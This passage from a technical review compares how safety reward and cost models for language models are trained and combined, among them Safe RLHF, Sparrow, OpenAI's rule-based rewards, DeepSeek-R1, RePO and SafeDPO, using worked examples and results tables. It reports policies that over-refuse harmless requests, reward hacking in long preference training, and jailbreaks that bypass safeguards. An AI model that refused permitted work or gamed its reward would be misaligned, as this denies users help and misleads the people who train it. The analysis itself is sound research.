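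Another reason to suspect the line is that the policy was trained to keep its average cost below a limit, yet its own cost model rejects 91% of its responses. The prompts may explain some of this, since many were jailbreaks that the policy wasn't trained on.

### XSTest and RewardBench

XSTest is a public benchmark for exaggerated caution. It includes both unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to crush the competition at a bake sale. Pandit and colleagues report scores of 0.91 and 0.96 for their cost model, compared with 0.07 and 0.32 for Safe RLHF's. This agrees with the result on the 1,000 responses.

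It is also subject to the same doubt. XSTest results depend on which side of a line each response falls, so a cost model that ranks responses well but puts its zero in the wrong place can do almost as badly as one that has learned nothing. The CS-RLHF cost model's scores were also higher than those of the human judges. If human judgment is the standard, these higher scores are disagreements too, and the new model may have erred in the opposite direction from the old one.

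RewardBench has the opposite limitation, since it tests only how a model orders answers. A cost model could pass every safety item on RewardBench while scoring every safe answer above zero. The two benchmarks are therefore most informative together. A cost model that did well on RewardBench's safety items but badly on XSTest would need a new cut-off or a correction for each prompt, while one that did badly on both would need retraining. Of the two, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports only XSTest results.

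### Other differences between the models

Even with a fair cut-off for both models, they would differ in more than their losses. The classifier started from a chat model that already had safety training, while the cost model of Dai and colleagues started from the original LLaMA-7B, which had none. A model that can already recognize refusals has an advantage on a test that contains many of them.

The training data also favoured the classifier. Pandit and colleagues collected safe answers containing alarming words, trained the classifier on them, and then tested both models on similar answers. Training on such answers is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but it would probably also have improved a cost model with a ranking loss, and the experiment doesn't include one trained on the same examples. They reran the comparison with their classifier trained on Safe RLHF's data, which addresses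 this difference. Isolating the effect of the ranking loss would also require starting both models from the same network and treating their scores the same way.

The judges may have shared the classifier's idea of safety, because team members reviewed responses in some of the tests and the team had also written the labelling rule. The answer about smuggling information in a dystopian story shows how much a label can depend on that rule. It recommends codes, encrypted messages and the Tor browser, which hides a user's identity online. The reviewers labelled it unsafe, and the classifier also rated it unsafe, with a score of 0.994. Other raters might well have considered it harmless advice for a novelist.

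### Training a policy with each cost model

The best evidence for the new cost model comes from policies trained with it. Pandit and colleagues combined each cost model with each of two methods of policy training, the one from Safe RLHF and their own fixed penalty. They then tested the four policies on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Human evaluators judged the responses, and so did WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team:

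| Cost model | Policy training | Safe, by humans | Safe and helpful, by humans | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

With the policy training unchanged, the new cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 points under the Safe RLHF method and by 24 under the fixed penalty. WildGuard's verdicts are close to the human verdicts, so the improvement doesn't depend only on the team's own standard of safety. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose by 17.5 and 23 points, so the new policies weren't simply refusing more often.

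These results also bear on the cut-off. If the older cost model's only fault were that its scores were uniformly too high, training should have pushed the policy harder to reduce them and made it too cautious. Instead, the policies trained with it were less safe. Either the older model ranked answers to jailbreak prompts poorly, or the conversion to a 0-to-1 scale misplaced the cut-off and the error did not affect training. The first would be a real weakness in the model's ranking, though better training data might fix it.

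Dai and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained a policy with the raw scores of a safety classifier, but the two experiments measured safety differently. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4's grades, which favoured a cost model that had learned degrees of harm. Pandit and colleagues counted safe and unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which favours a classifier trained on that kind of data. Neither experiment trained the same network on the same responses with and without the ranking terms and then measured how well each version ranked and classified responses.

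## Separate models for preference and for rules: Sparrow, rule-based rewards and DeepSeek-R1

A developer can train separate models on comparisons and absolute judgments instead of fitting both with one score. This removes the conflict between the two losses, but the developer still has to combine the two outputs into one reward. DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek have all built such systems, and each combined the outputs differently.

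### Sparrow's two models

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions and can search the web. Sparrow is based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues, who developed Safe RLHF a year later, cite Sparrow in the ablation where they trained a policy with a classifier's scores.

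Raters judged Sparrow in two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to make the chatbot break it. They graded the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team dropped the "unsure" grades and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow". It collected 14,576 of these adversarial dialogues. It trained the preference model on about 73,000 comparisons, including some from an earlier project.

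The preference model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options. The rule model is a classifier that takes a dialogue and one rule as input, and its underlying language model outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether Sparrow followed the rule. Training uses cross-entropy loss on that output. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier covers all 23 rules.

Even the preference model includes an absolute judgment, because raters could mark every reply in a comparison as bad. The loss then treats an imaginary reply with a score of 0 as the winner, much like the rejection option in Rho and Lee's design. With two real replies, the loss is 1.10 if both score 0 and 0.24 if both score −2, so training pushes bad replies below zero. A centring penalty keeps the average score near zero, so a score below zero means that a reply is worse than average, not that it is unsafe.

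Asking about specific rules made the labels more consistent. When two raters judged the same dialogues, their agreement was 0.53 on whether any specific harm rule had been broken and 0.37 on a single general rule against harmful statements. (The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

Glaese and colleagues also trained a rule-by-rule classifier and a general safety classifier on the same small set of dialogues. The rule-by-rule classifier had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general one. The general classifier used a new output layer instead of the language model's own "Yes" or "No", which may explain part of the difference. AUC doesn't measure whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate.

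### Multiplying two probabilities

When a user asks something, Sparrow generates eight replies and shows the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = σ(r − r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n).

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on validation data, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

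The averaging makes the penalty for breaking a single rule small. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of the 23 rules and a 99% chance of following each of the others. Its rule factor is 0.81, compared with 0.99 for a reply that is 99% likely to follow every rule. A reply that almost certainly breaks a rule can therefore win if raters like it somewhat better.

Whether it does win also depends on the prompt's offset, which comparisons leave undetermined. In this invented example, reply B breaks a rule and has a preference score one point higher than A's:

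| Preference scores of A and B, relative to the average | Combined score of A, which follows the rules | Combined score of B, which breaks one | Reply shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | B |
| 3 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | A |

The gap is 1 in both rows, so the ranking loss is the same. But the logistic function is almost flat at high scores, so the same gap has little effect there and the rules determine the outcome. The centring penalty and the "all bad" option give the offsets some meaning, but neither ties them to how serious a violation is.

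### Adding normalized scores

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them. Because the two models have different output ranges, they first normalize each score by subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation. The reward is the normalized preference score plus the mean of the normalized rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting.

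This gives preference and rules a fixed balance, but it penalizes rare violations more than common ones, whether or not they do more harm. Suppose the classifier's scores are all close to 0 or 1, and the team normalizes each rule separately, as its formula indicates. Breaking a rule that the policy violates 25% of the time then lowers the reward by 0.10, while breaking one that it violates 1% of the time lowers it by 0.44.

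In an ablation, policies trained only on the preference reward gave replies that raters liked much more than the original prompted model's, but they also broke rules more often. Adding the rule reward lowered the violation rate, as did adding adversarial questions to the training conversations. The policy with both additions had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred its replies to the original model's. The rule classifier thus corrects a fault in the preference reward, but a policy trained on rule scores alone might just decline to answer.

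After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. Training did not improve its results on five rules, including those on medical advice, stereotypes and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a shortage of data for these rules. They also suggest that many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rule tasks, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules. With separate models, the preference reward can encourage the behaviour that the rule reward is meant to discourage.

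### Yes-or-no judgments as features

Sparrow puts its classifier's output directly into the reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) instead feeds yes-or-no judgments into a small model and fits that model with a ranking loss. At OpenAI, where the team worked, raters with vague instructions had produced unhelpful safety data. Some had favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

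The method starts with 21 simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology, refuses the request, judges the user, or includes disallowed content. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the model's instructions. On this set, the largest model they tested judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%.

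Written rules then determine which combinations of statements are desirable. A request for help with a crime should get a brief refusal, a message about self-harm should get a gentler refusal, and a harmless request should get an answer. The rules sort responses into classes from ideal to disallowed, and the estimated probabilities of these classes serve as further features.

The total reward is

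R = h + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where h is the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, each φ is a feature, and each w is its weight. Mu and colleagues fit the weights on pairs of responses to the same prompt with a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)).

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. A language model writes four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, and the rules determine their order without human comparisons.

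Here is how the fit would work for three answers to the burglary request, with invented helpfulness scores and features that are all 0 or 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judges the user | Disallowed content | Total after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| A refusal that calls the user a criminal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| A full plan | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

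The helpfulness scores alone rank the answers in reverse order, with an average loss of 2.67 over the three pairs. For the polite refusal to score at least one point above the rude one, the weight on "judges the user" must be −1.5 or lower. For the rude refusal to score at least one point above the plan, the weight on "refuses" must also exceed the weight on "disallowed content" by at least 4.5. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are 2.25 for "refuses", −1.5 for "judges the user" and −2.25 for "disallowed content", which reduce the loss to zero.

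Fitting adjusts the rule weights to the helpfulness model's scores, whereas Sparrow's balance is fixed. If the helpfulness model gave the full plan a score of 10, the smallest sufficient weights would be 5.75 on refusing and −5.75 on disallowed content.

But the total's zero point is arbitrary, so a positive total doesn't mean that an answer is safe. In the table, the full plan scores 0.75, although the grader gives a probability of 1 that it contains disallowed content. Each answer either refuses or includes disallowed content, so adding 5 to the weights for both features would raise every total by 5 and leave the loss at zero. Mu and colleagues use weight decay, which favours small weights and avoids such solutions, but it doesn't make zero a safety boundary. The helpfulness score also has a different offset for each prompt, so they subtracted the reward of each prompt's ideal answer before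 plotting rewards across prompts.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, discard the absolute level even earlier. They select five of 100 safety rules for each pair of responses, rate both responses from 0 to 1 on each rule, and average the ratings. The response with the higher average is labelled as preferred, as in an ordinary comparison. Averages of 0.9 and 0.8 therefore produce the same training label as averages of 0.2 and 0.1. In January 2025, their reward model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, where only the order of responses counts.

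### Safety and over-refusal at OpenAI

Mu and colleagues compared three large policies. One used only helpfulness data. Another added comparisons from trained safety raters, who had graded responses from 1 to 7. The last used the helpfulness model and the fitted rules. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Policy | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
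|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained with rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human comparisons, but it avoided most of that policy's unnecessary refusals. The safety ranking was the same when an outside classifier, Llama Guard 2, was applied to responses to unsafe prompts from real users. It classified as safe 85.7% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2% from the rule-based policy, and 98.8% from the policy trained on human comparisons.

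The first human baseline, a policy trained on those comparisons, refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its reward model's data included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The team added refusals to the data by hand and trained the baseline again. With a rule, a grader checks directly for a refusal, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether the comparison data includes the right pair.

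Experiments with medium-sized policies show how much the weights matter:

| Reward | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety comparisons and fitted rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness and fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
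| Fitted rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Helpfulness and hand-set weights from −1 to 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness and hand-set weights from −10 to 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The paper's table seems to have the headings for safety and over-refusal the wrong way round. The columns here follow its text.)

Hand-set weights made the policy safer than fitted ones but increased unnecessary refusals, and multiplying them by ten increased both effects. The small weights hardly affected refusal style, probably because the helpfulness model's higher scores for longer refusals outweighed them. The fitted weights are not necessarily the best balance, since both the ranking they satisfy and its one-point margin were choices. A developer who cares more about safety might prefer the larger hand-set weights.

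Dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts changed little, so the rules provided most of the useful signal there. Adding fitted rules to the overcautious human-data model cut refusals of harmless requests by 16 points. Keeping the rules in a separate term let the team correct an existing reward model without retraining it.

### DeepSeek-R1's safety model

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly with rules that check answers in mathematics and programming, but it needed learned rewards for general conversation. The full report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025), describes the two models that provided those rewards.

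The team trained the helpfulness model with a pairwise loss on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with an average score difference above 1.

Guo and colleagues trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. They call this training "point-wise", meaning that the loss is computed on one response at a time. They give no formula, but the usual choice would be the logistic classification loss without a ranking term. The safety model evaluates both R1's reasoning and its final answer, while the helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer.

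DeepSeek-R1 assigns each general prompt to either the helpfulness data or the safety data and uses the reward from the matching model, not a weighted sum of the two scores. Llama 2 has a similar rule for tagged prompts, but it also has a threshold that catches unsafe responses to untagged prompts, which DeepSeek-R1 lacks. As described, the reward for a prompt in the helpfulness data includes no safety score. For a prompt in the safety data, a useful answer gets no more reward than a bare refusal if the safety model is equally sure that both are safe.

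### Group normalization and the absolute scale

R1's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

With four answers instead of 16, invented safety scores, and all other parts of the reward equal, two very different prompts give the same result:

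| Answer | Safety score, prompt with a clearly safe answer | Safety score, prompt with only unsafe answers | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO's advantages don't change when all the safety scores for a prompt are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. GRPO therefore uses the classifier only to compare answers to the same prompt, even though the classifier was trained on absolute labels. When all the answers are unsafe, GRPO also magnifies tiny differences in score that may be noise. The classifier may still have learned from the safety labels what harmful content looks like, but the score at which it separates safe from unsafe answers has no effect on this stage of training.

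GRPO adds the format and language rewards before it normalizes, so small differences in safety matter less when those rewards vary a lot between answers.

### What the R1 report leaves untested

The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* does not report the safety model's accuracy, false-alarm rate or calibration, or compare the model with versions trained on pairs or with a combined loss. Its results for successive stages of training cover knowledge, instruction following, programming and mathematics, but not safety. The last stage, which introduced the reward models, substantially raised scores on two tests of user preference, but how much it improved safety is unclear.

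Guo and colleagues conclude from several safety evaluations that the finished model is moderately safe, comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was safer when paired with a separate risk control system. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek advised developers who use its open models to add similar protection. The evaluations cover the whole system, so they provide little evidence about the pointwise loss.

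The team also used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well without giving better answers. Separating safety from helpfulness doesn't remove this risk, since a policy can exploit a classifier too.

### Scale without severity

A separate classifier avoids the distortion that a ranking loss can cause when comparisons and labels conflict. The labels and comparisons can also come from different prompts and raters, as they can with two heads on one network.

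That makes calibration easier but doesn't guarantee it. For their automatic evaluations, Mu and colleagues converted the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts using thresholds tuned on the hand-labelled responses, instead of assuming that 50% was the right cut-off. The absolute scale is useful for a filter that blocks responses above a fixed risk, but not for GRPO, which removes it by normalizing rewards.

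The drawback, as with CS-RLHF's classifier, is that safety labels contain little information about severity. If every rater would label both the full burglary plan and the hints on timing unsafe, a perfect classifier gives both the same score.

A helpfulness score can then reverse the order. Suppose the hints in the rule-based example have a helpfulness score of 1.5. After the penalty of 2.25 for disallowed content, their total is −0.75, while the full plan's is 0.75. The more harmful answer gets the higher reward because it is more helpful. This matters little if the policy also produces refusals, which score higher than both, but it matters more for jailbreak prompts that the policy almost never refuses, because nearly all the answers compared in training are then unsafe.

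Severity is a concern for reasoning models. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's stronger reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable when someone bypasses its safeguards. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an outside assessment of R1, therefore scores both whether a response is unsafe and how harmful it is. A developer could do the same in training by adding severity grades as features in a rule-based reward. The rules would have to rank a vague hint above a detailed plan, and the fitted penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh the plan's higher helpfulness score.

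Using separate outputs also means deciding how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Sparrow normalizes the two scores and adds them, OpenAI fits the weights to a ranking, and DeepSeek assigns each prompt to one of the two reward models. Safe RLHF requires the same decision because its reward model for helpfulness is separate from its cost model.

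## Using the cost score as a limit in policy training

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and adjusts the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, instead of fixing it in advance. The limit is a number on the cost scale, so the size of the cost scores matters as well as their order.

### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first set a strict goal. The policy should maximize helpfulness reward, provided that every response it can give to any prompt has a cost score of at most zero. This limit is the same boundary between safe and unsafe responses that the safety labels define.

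Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce such a rule, because it samples a few responses per prompt and improves an average. Dai and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where the developer chooses d. Setting d to 3 gives a limit of −3.

Training then maximizes

average reward − λ · (average cost + d).

The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it, which leaves more room for helpfulness. The update rule is

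log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost + d),

where α is a learning rate and the average cost is a moving average of recent scores.

Suppose the limit is −3, the multiplier λ is 1, and the learning rate is the 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used in the second and third rounds. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so log λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average is −5, λ falls to 0.92. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but λ also changes slowly once it is small. When λ is 0.1, an excess of 2 raises it by only 0.8%.

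### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

Suppose a policy gives two responses, with costs of 2 and −8. Their average is −3, which satisfies a limit of −3, even though the first response counts as unsafe because its cost is above zero.

Even if the cost scores were perfectly calibrated log-odds, limiting their average would not limit the share of unsafe responses. Scores of 2 and −8 imply an 88% and a 0.03% chance of being unsafe, or 44% on average. Two responses that both score −3 have the same average score, but their average chance of being unsafe is 4.7%.

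Whether the policy meets the limit also depends on the values of scores far below zero, which safety labels determine only weakly. If the safe response scored −4 instead of −8, its classification loss would rise by just 0.018, but the average cost would rise to −1 and the policy would break the limit.

The comparisons and the penalty on large scores have more effect on how far below zero a safe response scores. With the penalty at 0.01, the optimal score for a safe response is about −3.4 if training compares it only with an unsafe response, and about −5.5 if training compares it only with a more harmful safe one. The same refusal could therefore earn the policy more or less credit depending on which response it was paired with. By the third round, 83% of the pairs contained two safe responses, so the ranking of safe responses strongly influenced the average cost.

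### Moving the limit to −3

Dai and colleagues set the limit on the average cost at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. A limit of 0 still allows many responses to score above 0, and lowering the limit moves the whole distribution down.

The protection this gives depends on the spread of the scores. If costs follow a bell curve with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 3, about 16% of responses score above zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5, only about 2% do. Dai and colleagues introduce d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but a given d doesn't correspond to a particular probability. A limit of −3 also may not be equally strict in both rounds, since each round had its own cost model.

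In the last two rounds of policy training, the developers therefore enforced a limit stricter than zero, setting it relative to zero.

An average limit on cost can work even if the cost model puts zero in the wrong place for individual prompts. Suppose its scores are off by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Over a fixed set of prompts, these errors add the same constant to every policy's average cost, so a developer could cancel them by moving the limit by that constant. The safe-or-unsafe labels still help the developer choose a sensible limit in advance. Dai and colleagues note that without the classification ability and the multiplier updates, their method reduces to subtracting cost from reward with a fixed weight.

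### Results for the trained policies

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45%. The prompts covered the 14 categories of harm and included some that researchers had written to break earlier policies.

The policy didn't achieve this just by refusing. In human comparisons, its Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses against other models, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

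Dai and colleagues also tested seven fixed weights on the cost score, from 0.01 to 100. With weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, the policy improved on one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. This supports adapting the weight during training. However, if the multiplier converges, it becomes a fixed weight, so part of the advantage may come from finding a value that the seven settings missed.

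These results don't show that the cost score is calibrated. If a developer multiplied every cost and the limit by five, the same policies would meet the limit, and dividing λ by five would keep the training objective the same. But the implied probabilities would change, so two cost models could produce equally safe policies while only one gives accurate probabilities.

The drop in harmful responses also reflects three rounds of new prompts and human judgments. Dai and colleagues didn't repeat all three rounds with a cost model trained without safe-or-unsafe labels, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the classification term.

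### Penalizing each violation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones. Its method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. Costs of 2 and −8 become 2 and 0, which average 1 instead of −3, so the safe response no longer offsets the unsafe one.

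RePO divides each batch of responses at the zero line. It trains the policy only for helpfulness on responses that cost zero or less. On the others, it subtracts the cost objective, weighted by λ, from the helpfulness objective. After each batch,

λ(new) = λ(old) + α · average of max(C, 0),

up to a fixed maximum. The weight never falls, even when the policy stops producing unsafe responses.

With RePO, scores far below zero no longer affect the penalty, but errors in where the cost model places zero matter much more. If a cost model gives the burglary plan a score of −1 and the hints −3, RePO trains the policy to make both more helpful. Moving the limit can't correct this if the error differs between prompts. The classification term is therefore more important for RePO than for the average limit in Safe RLHF.

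Peng and colleagues tested the averaging problem directly. They started with a policy whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost didn't make the policy safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also compared complete training methods, including SACPO, which applies direct preference optimization to safety and helpfulness in separate steps:

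| Starting model | Training method | Average cost | Responses at or below zero | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
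| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

(GPT-4 judged responses to a different mix of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.)

The Safe RLHF policy based on Alpaca-7B has an average cost of −12.50, but more than 9% of its responses have a cost above zero. RePO reduces that share to about 4%. It also raises the helpfulness reward by 1.01 over the original Alpaca-7B, while Safe RLHF lowers it by 0.71.

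Peng and colleagues regard the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified cost. But the two methods also update λ differently, and RePO lowered the average cost further. A Safe RLHF policy trained with a stricter limit might have narrowed the gap.

The cost model is also an imperfect judge, because Peng and colleagues used it for both training and evaluation. For Alpaca-7B, it rates Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rates SACPO as safer. Both rank RePO first, so its advantage doesn't depend only on the cost model used to train it.

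### A statistical test of the average

A policy can also meet the limit by luck on a small sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) reserve some prompts for a final test and release the policy only if the test shows with high confidence that its average cost is below the limit. Otherwise, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can use an earlier model.

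The test computes an upper bound,

upper bound = average cost + t · s / √m,

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the chosen confidence. With 4,000 responses, a standard deviation of 8 and 90% confidence, the bound is 0.16 above the average. If the limit is 0, a policy with an average of −0.2 passes, and one with −0.1 fails.

During training, Chittepu and colleagues add a larger multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost, so that the policy has a margin for the final test. This favours a narrower spread of costs as well as a lower average.

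The guarantee concerns the average cost, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Suppose that half of 4,000 responses cost 2 and the other half cost −8. The upper bound on the average cost is about −2.9, so the policy passes a test with a limit of 0 even though half of its responses are on the unsafe side. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the average cost of a sample follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples.

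A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues dropped the classification terms and trained the cost model only on harm comparisons. The method can limit the risk that the policy's average score exceeds 0, but the loss doesn't make 0 the boundary between safe and unsafe.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. The permitted failure rate was 10%, and if the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 4%. However, every policy passed the final test, so the trials provide little evidence of how well the test catches bad policies.

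With Llama 3.2 3B and one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12. The new method met all five. GPT-4 compared the two policies on 100 prompts. The new method won 46% of comparisons and lost 29% on harmlessness, and won 55% and lost 30% on helpfulness.

The Safe RLHF baseline in this experiment used the same cost model, trained without labels. GPT-4 judged its responses more harmless than the starting policy's on 77% of the prompts and less harmless on 6%. So a policy can become much safer without a classification term, which is expected if an error in the zero point only shifts the average limit.

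### A fixed penalty on the average

CS-RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues combine with a separate safety classifier, avoids adjusting a multiplier. It maximizes

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0),

with a fixed λ. The formula resembles RePO's, but it takes the maximum after averaging. With costs of 2 and −8 and a limit of 0, RePO applies a penalty and this formula doesn't. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and argue that a constraint on every response would make training brittle.

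Offsetting is much less of a problem on the classifier's scale because its costs are estimated probabilities, which can't fall below 0. The logistic function converts scores of 2 and −8 to 0.88 and 0.0003, which average 0.44. If the average cost is limited to 0.1, at most a fifth of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average cost is also the expected share of unsafe responses, so a developer could limit that share directly.

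Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under the fixed penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, λ must be at least 200. (The theorem also covers negative rewards, but the argument then needs twice that weight, because two policies' rewards can differ by up to 20.)

In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ instead of calculating it from the largest reward. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. The "certifiable" guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to the policies they tested.

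In the paper's experiments, human evaluators preferred the full method, with both the classifier and the fixed penalty, in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That figure doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the classifier's.

### Training without a harm ranking

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict rule that no response may be unsafe, and drops both the cost model and the harm comparisons. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against a reference policy.

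If unsafe responses had a reward of minus infinity, the optimal policy would never produce them. It would choose among safe responses according to their helpfulness and their probability under the reference policy. To approximate this, SafeDPO starts with helpfulness comparisons and uses the safety labels to edit them:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
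- If both responses are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. For these pairs, the loss is −log σ(g − Δ), where g measures how far training has raised the safe response's probability relative to the unsafe one's. At the start, g is 0, so a margin of 10 raises the strength of the update from 0.5 to almost 1. With the paper's settings, the strength returns to 0.5 only after the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The updates against unsafe responses therefore hardly weaken during training. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimal policy, but a margin of 50 made the trained policy less helpful.

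They compared SafeDPO with other ways of training on the same 27,000 pairs. The unified cost model of Safe RLHF judged safety, and the helpfulness scale gives 0 to the starting policy and 10 to ordinary DPO on helpfulness comparisons:

| Training pairs | Margin | Responses at or below zero | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0 | 38.6% | 10.00 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 10 | 51.6% | 9.18 |
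| Helpfulness comparisons with a safe preferred response | 0 | 50.5% | 9.04 |
| Harm comparisons | 0 | 76.8% | 1.04 |
| Harm comparisons | 10 | 93.9% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | 10 | 97.2% | 4.86 |

Removing pairs where an unsafe response was preferred wasn't enough. Swapping the responses in those pairs also teaches the policy to avoid the unsafe one. Adding a label-based margin to the harm comparisons raised the share of safe responses by 17 percentage points, which is consistent with evidence from reward models that labels and rankings can be combined effectively.

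Human evaluators judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting policy. Each method had 200 responses, so the difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is about two responses. Evaluators rated 49.9% of SafeDPO's responses helpful, compared with 49.7% for Safe RLHF.

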